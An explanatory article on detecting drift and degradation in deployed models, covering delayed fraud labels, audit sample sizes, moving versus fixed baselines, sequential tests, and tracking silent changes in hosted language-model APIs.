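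These datasets kept the models current but could not serve as a fixed baseline, because they grew with every contribution and were used to train the models. If a model's score on its golden dataset rises from one week to the next, the model may have improved, or someone may have added easy examples. Operators can solve this by freezing a copy of each dataset, keeping it out of training and testing every new model version on it. The frozen copy shows whether a new version has lost an old ability. It contains no new attacks, so operators also need a recent test set, which they can't complete until the true answers arrive.

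Updating seventy models weekly produces 3,640 new versions a year, so a test at the 5% level would reject about 180 sound ones by chance.

### Unfinished and one-sided fraud records

In fraud detection, the true answer typically arrives 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Recent months therefore always appear to have less fraud than they really do. Suppose 1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent every month, and customers report 60% of the fraud within 30 days. The latest month will then show a fraud rate of 0.6%, which a careless analyst will mistake for an improvement.

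A fairer comparison uses months at the same age, such as January's and February's payments, each after 30 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists this kind of extrapolation as one substitute for complete answers, but notes that customers may start to report faster or slower and that the frauds they report early may differ from the rest.

Late answers can make an accuracy monitor useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that sounds when precision falls more than 5% below its baseline. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when answers were immediate, but it lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each when answers were a week late. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not sound before the simulation ended.

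Some true answers never arrive. If a bank blocks a payment, it may not find out whether the payment was genuine. If it approves a fraudulent one, it relies on somebody complaining to find out, and in money laundering nobody does. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that evaluating a model only on verified cases can give biased results when the model's own decisions determine which cases are verified. The same problem arises in policing when officers record crime only where the software sends them.

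A hypothetical bank handles 100,000 payments a month and flags 1,000 of them. Investigators confirm fraud in 300 of those. The bank doesn't know that 1% of the 99,000 unflagged payments are also fraudulent.

| | Before | After hidden fraud doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed fraud among them | 300 | 300 |
| Hidden fraud among the rest | 990 | 1,980 |
| Share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | 30% | 30% |
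| Share of all fraud that the bank catches | 23% | 13% |

The bank's reports would contain only the figures that stay the same. Retraining could make the problem worse if the bank treats every unflagged payment as legitimate, because the new model would learn from 1,980 examples that this kind of fraud is normal.

### Two worlds with identical inputs

Without true answers, many operators monitor the inputs and the scores, often with the two-sample comparisons used elsewhere for drift. These monitors can detect input drift, but not concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

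1. In world A, 1% of the unflagged payments are fraudulent. In world B, 2% are. The payments themselves look the same in both worlds, so P(X) is identical.
2. The bank runs the same model in both, so the scores f(X) also follow the same distribution.
3. A monitor computes its reading from the inputs and scores by some formula, M = g(X, f(X)). Identical ingredients give M the same distribution in both worlds.
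4. An alarm is therefore equally likely in both. If the bank has tuned the monitor to give a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, it will also sound 5% of the time in world B.

The argument holds for any formula g, so neither a better statistic nor more data would help. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a stronger version. Even if the bank also has every answer that has arrived so far, it could see the same observations whether none or all of today's automatically approved payments are fraudulent. To rule out either extreme, the bank has to assume something about how quickly fraud changes.

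Solozobov ran the experiment on 590,540 online payments covering 182 days. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then used three kinds of monitor to track its scores, 52 input features and its uncertainty over five further periods. When he added noise to three of the features, the combined reading moved away from normal in all five periods. When he relabelled growing numbers of fraudulent payments as legitimate and left the features alone, the combined reading did not move away from normal in any period. By the last period, the relabelling had cut the fraud rate from 3.4% to 0.2% and the model's F1 from 0.142 to 0.008, but every monitor gave the same reading as it would have without the relabelling.

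That result was certain in advance because the monitors never used the labels, so the experiment is best read as an illustration of the argument. It covered three of the seven types of substitute signal that Solozobov lists. The others include customer complaints and early fraud reports, which do carry information about outcomes. He also rates disagreement between two models as moderately useful against concept drift, but by the argument above, it cannot help if the inputs stay the same and neither model has learned from newer outcomes.

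These monitors are still worth running because real fraudsters rarely leave the inputs completely unchanged. A new trick may involve new shops, amounts or times of day. Another of Solozobov's tests combined noise in the features with wrong labels, and the monitors responded in all five periods. But they had responded just as reliably to the noise alone, so their alarms did not show that the labels had changed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* reports an intermediate case, in which precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while the monitors that used no labels gave only sporadic alerts. Such alerts had also appeared before the decline, and they did not track its size.

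### Auditing payments that nobody flagged

The direct way to distinguish world A from world B is to investigate a random sample of the payments the model let through. An investigator can call the customers this week instead of waiting for complaints.

The number of cases to audit follows from a standard formula, of the type that NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives. Let p₀ be the old rate of hidden fraud and p₁ the higher rate that the bank wants to detect:

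n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For an increase from 1% to 2%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14 = 0.2815. Dividing by 0.01 and squaring gives 792, or roughly 800 cases. The formula approximates the distribution of fraud counts with a bell curve. An exact calculation gives about 900 cases, with an alarm at 15 or more frauds.

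Rarer fraud needs a much larger audit. The last column assumes that investigators can check 80 cases a day. One company could label that many malware samples a day, according to a study cited in *Telosian* (Olarra Maldonado, Meeuwissen and colleagues).

| Rise in hidden fraud | Cases to audit | Time at 80 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 10 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 100 days |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 | 2.7 years |

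In each row, the auditors would expect to find about eight frauds at the old rate and 16 at the new one. With smaller counts, the increase would be too easy to mistake for chance, so when fraud is ten times rarer, the audit has to be ten times larger.

Two complications increase the number of cases needed. First, the formula treats the old rate of 1% as known. If that rate comes from an earlier audit, each of the two audits needs about 1,800 cases. Second, investigators overlook some fraud. If they recognise only 70% of it, the rates they measure are 0.7% and 1.4%, and the audit needs about 1,140 cases instead of 800. If they become worse at recognising fraud, the audit will understate the rise or miss it.

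Deng simulated audits on past payments with known answers to measure how they affect the total workload. The bank approves low-scoring payments automatically only if recent audits show that the fraud rate among them is below a limit, and its staff review the rest. On the same online payments that Solozobov used, with answers three days late, staff had to review 27.0% of payments when the bank audited 5% at random, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. With too few audits, the bank could not justify approving as many payments automatically, and with too many, the audits themselves took up staff time. The best audit rate was different for other datasets.

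Old audits lose value, because fraud may have changed since. Deng adds an allowance for this:

current fraud rate ≤ upper limit from the audits + L × average age of the audits

where L is the fastest rise that the bank considers plausible. In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. Allowing for chance, and for the many thresholds and dates tested, the upper limit was 1.906%, just inside the bank's 2%. The audits were 15.2 days old on average. With L set to zero, the bank could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. With an L above about 0.006 percentage points a day, that group would have failed the test. The audits alone cannot establish L, so someone has to choose it and defend the choice.

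### Substitutes and tests just below the threshold

Score distributions take almost no computation and are available within minutes, so they make a good first check. Prati and de Faria also use the scores to fill in missing answers. Until its true answer arrives, a payment with a 3% predicted risk counts as 0.03 of a fraud. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's calibration. In world B the model still gives the risks it learned in world A, so the estimate stays at the old level until real answers replace it. In their tests, the method recovered the true recall in some real settings but corrected precision only partly.

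Banks also have investigators review payments that fell just below the alert threshold, and they lower the threshold if many of those payments are suspicious. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, found that this was a common way to tune money-laundering alerts. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) reports that banks generally reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and that some also did so after events such as a surge in alerts. Hidden fraud causes no surge, so it could go on for up to two years before a review.

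One Hong Kong bank used a machine-learning model to dismiss low-risk alerts automatically. Staff checked a sample of the dismissals, and the bank tracked the percentage that were wrong. This audit covered only payments that had already set off an alert.

Testing payments near the threshold finds more fraud per hour of work than a random audit if the scores still rank payments well, but it misses a new scheme that gets low scores. Suppose 2,000 of the example bank's 99,000 unflagged payments lie just below the threshold, and all 990 additional frauds score lower than those payments. Investigators could check all 2,000 and find no increase in fraud.

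The bank can combine the two by auditing 400 payments from the band below the threshold and 400 from the other 97,000. Each fraud found in the band then counts as five, and each fraud found among the lower-scoring payments counts as about 243. The estimate for the lower-scoring payments is crude, since finding one more or one fewer fraud changes it by about 243, but auditing only the band would give no estimate for them.

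## Slow decline that a moving baseline absorbs

A bank that audits random payments every month can still miss a slow decline if it compares each audit only with the last few. The American retailer Target uses a similar comparison to monitor its product search and recommendations. *MOSS* (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor, whose design would work equally well for fraud or camera alerts.

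Every four hours, MOSS samples products, and a language model scores from 1 to 10 how well each recommended item suits the product it appears beside. A pair that scores 3 or less sets off an alert. For each type of recommendation, such as substitutes or bundles, MOSS records the mean score, the share of pairs that set off alerts and the number of pairs. In one run of 1,773 pairs, the mean score was 5.54 and 28.4% of pairs set off alerts.

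### Two checks for drift

After each run, the program makes two comparisons:

| Check | What it compares | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | The current run with the last 7 days | Score down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | 2.5 points, or 25 percentage points |
| Gradual | The last 7 days with the last 30 days | Score down 1.0 point, or alert rate up 10 percentage points | 2.0 points, or 20 percentage points |

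A sudden rise of 2.0 points also triggers an alert, because it is more likely to come from faulty data than from better recommendations. Using two window lengths makes sense because, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), short windows detect sudden drift better but may miss gradual change, while long windows may miss rapid drift.

MOSS has been in use for more than six months, but Nesen and colleagues report no detections or false alarms from either drift check. MOSS is confirmed to have found two faults, both through low scores for individual pairs. The team chose the drift thresholds by judgement and has not yet measured the checks' detection delay or false alarm rate. Until it does, the best way to estimate what the checks can detect is to calculate it.

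### How fast a decline has to be

Suppose the mean score falls by r points every day and each run scores the same number of pairs. The 7-day average then equals the score 3.5 days ago, and the 30-day average equals the score 15 days ago. The gap between them is

(15 − 3.5) · r = 11.5 · r

The gap reaches 1.0 only if the score falls by at least 0.087 points a day, or 2.6 points in 30 days. A slower fall never triggers the score warning, however long it lasts. At 0.08 points a day, the mean would drop from 5.54 to the bottom of the scale in about eight weeks, and the gap would never exceed 0.92. The abrupt check would not trigger either, because it requires a steady fall of 0.43 points a day.

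The alert rate is probably more sensitive. When Target compared an old and a new method of choosing bundles, the mean scores differed by 2.25 points and the alert rates by 31.8 percentage points, or about 14 percentage points for each point of score. If a decline over time follows the same pattern, the alert rate would trigger a warning when the mean score falls by about 0.06 points a day. The score could still fall by up to 1.8 points a month without a warning.

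MOSS weights each run by its number of pairs, so the calculation holds only if that number stays steady. If Target doubled its sample, then a week later the 30-day average would be centred 12.8 days back instead of 15. The score would have to fall by 0.107 points a day to trigger a warning, so collecting more data would temporarily make the check less sensitive. The 30-day window also includes the latest seven days. Leaving them out would lower the required fall to 0.067 points a day, or 2.0 a month, with no downside. The check is weakest just after launch. With only two weeks of history, the score must fall by 0.29 points a day to trigger a warning.

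A moving baseline can also cancel a correct warning. Suppose the alert rate jumps from 28% to 42% and stays there. This jump of 14 percentage points is just too small to trigger the abrupt check. The gradual check starts to warn after six and a half days but stops about two days later, because enough bad runs have by then entered the 30-day average to raise the baseline. The recommendations are still as poor, but an engineer who sees the warning disappear may assume the problem is gone. A jump of 13 points would trigger neither check.

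### What a fixed baseline catches

A fixed baseline would eventually reveal all these declines. The table assumes that the score had long been stable before it began to fall, and that a warning requires a gap of 1.0 point between the 7-day average and the baseline.

| Fall per day | Fall in 30 days | Warning with the 30-day moving baseline | Warning with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | Never | After 54 days |
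| 0.05 | 1.5 | Never | After 24 days |
| 0.08 | 2.4 | Never | After 16 days |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | After 21 days | After 14 days |

But a fixed baseline also triggers warnings for legitimate changes. Suppose the mean score swings two points either side of its yearly average because Christmas gifts are harder to match than garden furniture. The gap between MOSS's two averages would never exceed about 0.4 points, so this seasonal swing would trigger no warnings. A fixed baseline set at the yearly average would trigger warnings at every run for about four months of the year.

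Improvements also make a fixed baseline obsolete. Target's new method of choosing bundles raised the mean score from 4.68 to 6.93 in an offline comparison. With a baseline from the old method, the new one could lose 3.25 points before anyone received a warning. Staff therefore have to replace the baseline after a real improvement. But if they replace it whenever it becomes a nuisance, they are moving the baseline by hand, and small losses can add up just as they can over a chain of small approved updates. Keeping the original baseline alongside the newer one takes almost no effort and preserves a record of the total change.

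*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce, implements both designs and notes that the fixed one needs much less computing. Nesen and colleagues recommend supplementing their moving baselines by regularly rescoring a fixed set of pairs. This rescoring would reveal a change in the language model that does the scoring, but not a slow decline in the recommendations, because the pairs never change.

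### Four simulated robots and a slow sensor fault

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied how fast a sensor fault has to grow before a monitor detects it. Hong used four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) that had learned to move by trial and error. For each robot, Hong trained a neural network to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. Corrupted readings should make these predictions worse.

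Each trial lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and served as a fixed baseline. Hong then added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings, increasing it by a fixed amount ε at every step. Three families of detector monitored the prediction error:

- The first smoothed the error and raised an alarm if it stayed several standard deviations above the baseline.
- The second looked for an increase in the error's variance over 50 steps.
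- The third raised an alarm when errors exceeded the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline, without any smoothing.

With every detector, the share of trials with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of ε. That range depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For the first family, it was between 0.0001 and 0.001 for Ant, but between 0.007 and 0.012 for Hopper. Hopper's network made the most accurate predictions of the four, so good predictions did not guarantee early detection. Making the networks smaller or larger hardly changed the threshold.

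The threshold has a different cause from the one in MOSS. Hong's baseline was fixed, and slow faults went undetected because the trial ended before they grew large enough. A fault growing at 0.0001 per step had shifted the readings by only 0.07 after 700 steps. A trial ten times as long would probably have revealed slower faults, but waiting longer does not help with MOSS because its baseline moves with the decline.

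No detector responded to a fault that swung back and forth every 100 steps, even at the highest setting. Hong argues that the positive and negative errors cancel out, but this is doubtful because the program squares the prediction errors before any detector uses them, which makes cancellation impossible. For most settings, a simpler explanation is that the oscillating fault was too small. At ε = 0.01, it never exceeded 0.01, while the growing fault reached 7 by the end of the trial. Size does not fully explain the result at the highest setting, where the oscillation reached 0.5. A fault growing by 0.0007 per step reaches about the same size in 700 steps, and some detectors caught faults growing that slowly. A fair test would compare growing and oscillating faults of the same maximum size.

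Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell over before any detector raised an alarm. At ε = 0.05 it fell an average of 25 steps after the fault began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper was already unstable, and fell in about half the trials even when there was almost no fault, but larger faults made it fall much sooner. When damage happens this quickly, an operator needs a safeguard that does not depend on detecting drift.

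### Why CUSUM raised so many false alarms

Hong also tried CUSUM, a chart that adds up small deviations, and reports a false positive rate above 95% when there was no drift. According to Hong, this happened because CUSUM assumes a stable level of noise, while the prediction error rises and falls as the robot moves. The paper doesn't give the chart's settings.

Suppose the chart's allowance k is half a standard deviation, its alarm threshold h is five, and the prediction error averages 0.6 standard deviations more in the last 700 steps than in the first 300. The 0.1 above the allowance keeps adding up, and the chart raises an alarm after about 26 steps on average, although the sensors are working perfectly.

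The length of the trial may also have contributed. Even with ideal data, a two-sided chart with these settings raises a false alarm every 465 readings on average, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 700 readings is about 78%. If Hong used similar settings and counted trials with any alarm, false alarms expected on ideal data would account for most of the 95%. Raising h to about 8.4 would reduce the chance to 5% on ideal data, but the average delay in detecting a half-sigma shift would grow from 38 readings to 91.

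The result is a good reason not to apply a textbook CUSUM to a raw signal that wanders, but it doesn't show that CUSUM fails in general. An operator can take the baseline from many normal periods, correct for known influences such as speed or time of day, and choose the alarm threshold h by running the chart on recordings without drift.

Tuning a detector to limit false alarms can also make it miss real changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a carefully tuned Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM. It stayed within its false alarm limit but detected a real change in only 8% of runs. In Singh's simulations, a detector called MMD rarely raised false alarms at its default settings but almost always missed a gradual shift in people's ages. A low false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector works unless the operator has also tested it on a known change.

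### Checking as often as you like

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new case increases the chance of a false alarm, just as running many tests at once does. In Li's experiments, a common method that repeated a 5% test on recent data raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction is much too strict here because consecutive tests use nearly the same data.

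A confidence sequence stays valid however often the analyst looks at the data and whenever they stop. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. These intervals have to be wider, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives some that stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes.

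Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turned this into an alarm for deployed models. The operator chooses a measure of harm, such as the error rate, and a tolerance. The alarm sounds when

lower limit for the current error rate > upper limit for the baseline error rate + tolerance

Suppose a retailer's staff checked 1,000 random recommendations in a good period and found 100 poor ones. The baseline error rate is 10%, and a standard formula puts its upper limit at 13.9%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower limit for new recommendations exceeds 18.9%. For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple formula by Howard and colleagues gives this lower limit after t checks:

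observed error rate − 0.85 · √[(ln ln 2t + 3.34) / t]

If 25% of the new recommendations are poor, the limit rises as follows:

| Recommendations checked | Observed error rate | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 25% | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 18.8% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 20.6% |

The alarm sounds after about 1,035 checks. If the true error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 10%, with 5% from the baseline's limit and 5% from the sequence. An ordinary lower limit would pass 18.9% after about 140 checks, but it doesn't guarantee that limit on false alarms. Howard and colleagues advise against the simple formula unless ease of calculation matters most. With their narrower intervals, the alarm would sound after roughly 550 checks or fewer.

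### Alarms for harmful change only

This alarm solves much of the fixed baseline's problem with legitimate change. When Christmas gifts replace garden furniture, the scores may shift a lot, but the alarm stays silent as long as staff still rate about one in ten recommendations as poor.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones. They counted a distortion as harmful only if it raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently did so, although it arguably looks milder to a human eye than the other distortions, blurring the digits and drawing a zigzag across them. In a second experiment, with photographs of animals and vehicles, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A monitor based on the images' appearance could easily have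 raised alarms for distortions that were not consistently harmful.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested conformal test martingales, which check for any change by ranking each new case among all the earlier ones. The martingales gave similar readings for harmless and harmful slow drift. Evidence of a change can also fade over time, because the changed cases join the ones used for comparison and become what Podkopaev and Ramdas call the "new normal". Their own test avoids this by keeping its baseline error rate fixed.

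The test is slow to detect a decline after a long record of good performance because, if conditions keep changing, it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the true rate is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and 25% after that. The average passes 15% only after another 500 cases. If the first 10,000 cases were at 10%, it would take another 5,000.

An average over all cases can also hide harm to a small group. Li simulated a mild drop in the quality of a language model's answers on one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor of the overall average never did, even with expert-level scores for 30% of the answers.

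### Betting against the system

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead of the average since the start. Their method works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the error rate is above a limit ε. After each case, it multiplies its money by

1 + λ · (z − ε)

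where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.15 and λ = 1, an error multiplies the money by 1.85 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.85. After error, correct, error, correct, error, the monitor has 4.6 units.

If the true error rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the bet is fair. A lower error rate makes it a losing bet. A gambler who never has the odds in his favour has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning one unit into 20, no matter how long he plays. So if the error rate never exceeds 15%, an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever going off. If the error rate is 25% from the start, the money reaches 20 units after roughly 95 cases. The confidence sequence in the earlier example needed far more cases, partly because it allowed for uncertainty about the baseline, while this test takes the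 15% limit as given.

A long period of low error delays detection here too. At an error rate of 10%, the monitor steadily loses money and has almost nothing left to bet after 1,000 cases. If the error rate then rises to 25%, a monitor that always bets the same fraction needs about 2,750 cases to reach 20 units. Betting less during losing streaks reduces the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy for their own test, which is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. In betting terms, the monitor restarts with one unit whenever it has less than one left, much as a CUSUM returns to zero.

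Restarting weakens the guarantee because the monitor will now eventually raise a false alarm. Setting the alarm at 20 units guarantees only an average of at least 20 cases before the first false alarm. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 cases, the operator has to set the alarm at 10,000 units. In the example, a rise to 25% would then take about 290 cases to detect, however long the good period had lasted. Larger increases take fewer cases to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its own restarting method shrinks as the harm grows.

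### Fewer true answers

All these tests need true answers, although the answers can arrive late or in batches. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by having a second model predict the rest. Suppose the second model's predictions give an error rate of 12% across 1,500 unchecked cases. In 100 cases that people have checked, its predictions give 15%, but the true rate is 20%. The monitor adds that five-point difference to its estimate, raising it from 12% to 17%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a better model makes the estimate more precise.

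In a test on increasingly noisy images, the monitor received one case with its true answer and 15 without at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised its alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method did so at about step 800. A method that used no true answers raised no alarm during the test. With a language model answering questions, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. The improvements are useful but modest, and the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

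Other methods try to work without new true answers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes one from 2024 that trains a separate model to estimate the errors. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods' guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check. If fraud doubles while the payments look the same, the estimated errors will not change.

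An operator may want to detect any change when nobody can say in advance what harm would look like. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a betting monitor that learns from past data what to bet on. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the text, and the monitor bets on those whose answers seem to be changing. The monitor compares each new case with a fixed set of as few as 30 cases from before the change.

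They tested it at a San Francisco hospital system on AI-drafted medical notes and the doctors' corrections, from 60 days before and after a known software update. The monitors that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. The questions also helped to explain the alarm by showing that, after the update, doctors less often had to reorganise the notes or delete irrelevant material. Many of the doctors said the notes had improved, so an alarm restricted to harmful change should not have gone off.

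## Monitors built on hosted language models that change without notice

Some companies now use a language model to review messages for scams, payments for signs of fraud, or the commands that an AI agent is about to run. The operator writes a prompt describing what to flag and sends each case through an API to a model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI or Google. The operator controls the prompt and the threshold, but the provider can change the model, software or hardware without telling its customers. If a change makes the model stricter, flags will rise, and the operator may mistake this for an increase in scams and spend weeks investigating it.

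### Model names and dated snapshots

Some model names are aliases, which the provider points to newer models over time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give the example of "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek has pointed to several successive versions since May 2024. Of the nine providers they examined, five document how to request a snapshot, a dated version that should stay the same. Only two list the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

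Even a snapshot can run on changing software and hardware. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports on 69,600 responses collected from OpenAI between March and May 2026, using one prompt and fixed settings. Each response came with a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced it. The four dated snapshots in the test returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a snapshot's responses. A new code may reflect only a different server, so it doesn't prove that the model's answers have changed. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

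### A baseline from a single token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs, along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these as a baseline. Every hour, the paper's program sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and stores the logprobs. A prompt unrelated to any real task works because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt.

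Logprobs also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because providers process requests in batches with other customers' requests and on different machines. The program therefore compares averages from two sets of requests:

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the mean logprobs of token i in the two sets, and n is the number of tokens. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Mean logprob, first day | Mean logprob, second day | Gap |
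|---|---|---|---|
| = | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −3.4 | 1.4 |
| y | −3.1 | −1.7 | 1.4 |

S is 3.3 / 3 = 1.1. A gap of 1 means a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five models, the single-letter method had an AUROC of 0.915 and often detected a single step of retraining on one conversation. A rival method that asked 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the single-letter method and $332 with the algebra questions.

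The team then tracked 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. They did not know when the real changes occurred, so they chose a strict alarm rule. Each hour the program compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. It raised an alarm if S was both above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year. All but three affected models whose weights anyone can download, although most of the tracked endpoints served such models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that many changes of system fingerprint barely affect the output, though the two studies covered different months.

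The count probably leaves out many smaller changes, because S had to exceed 1.0. The rule also uses a moving baseline, so it could miss a change if a provider shifted its traffic to a new model over ten days.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said that they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, but no provider confirmed a particular change. Jumps of 12 standard deviations are unlikely to be chance, but they don't show whether the provider changed the model, the software or the hardware. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

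*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares an endpoint's replies to a fixed set of prompts, using 800 short requests per check. The monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Even so, an operator whose surveillance system used that endpoint might have seen no difference in what the system flagged. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 set off an alarm. When an endpoint varies this much, the operator has no clear date on which to look for a cause.

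### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned token log probabilities (logprobs). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. B3IT uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

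The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If the two leading tokens have scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of choosing the first over the second at temperature T are e^((z₁ − z₂)/T). Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.05. The table shows how often the model chooses that token over the other before and after the update.

| First token's lead before the update | T = 1 | T = 0.01 |
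|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 50% → 51% | 50% → 99% |
| 2 | 88% → 89% | 100% → 100% |

At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model is obvious from a tied prompt and invisible from an ordinary one. Exact ties ought to be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and conditions vary slightly between requests, so in practice they are easy to find. B3IT works as follows:

1. Send many short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep five that produced more than one answer.
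2. Send each of the five 50 times and store the mix of answers as a baseline.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the baseline.

If an update breaks the ties, each prompt gives the same answer all three times. An evenly tied prompt also does this by chance one time in four, but if the answers are independent, all five prompts would do it together only once in 1,024 checks. With hourly checks, raising an alarm each time would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait for a second or third check to confirm the change.

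In the field test, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers had stayed near the baseline for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. The provider Together AI's public changelog directly supports one of the eight, because on 29 January the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Two others may be connected with Together's replacement of a DeepSeek model a few days earlier, but that evidence is weaker because those two endpoints belonged to other companies.

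Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, or $0.52 on the cheaper endpoints in the field test. This is more than checks with the single letter "x" cost, but the closest competing text-only method cost $67 a year for similar accuracy. A wider search found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. These inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so the operator has to find new ones after a major change.

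Providers can also obstruct such checks, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there. A provider that recognised the test prompts could keep its answers to them constant. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend keeping some prompts private and replacing them from time to time.

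### Five hundred prime numbers

An endpoint check shows that something has changed, but to learn whether a monitor's decisions have changed, the operator has to test it on cases like those it reviews. A 2023 study shows that a poor choice of test cases can give badly misleading results.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first version of the study, they asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

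The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It also reported a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, which showed that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". The default answer had reversed, and a test containing only primes made this look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

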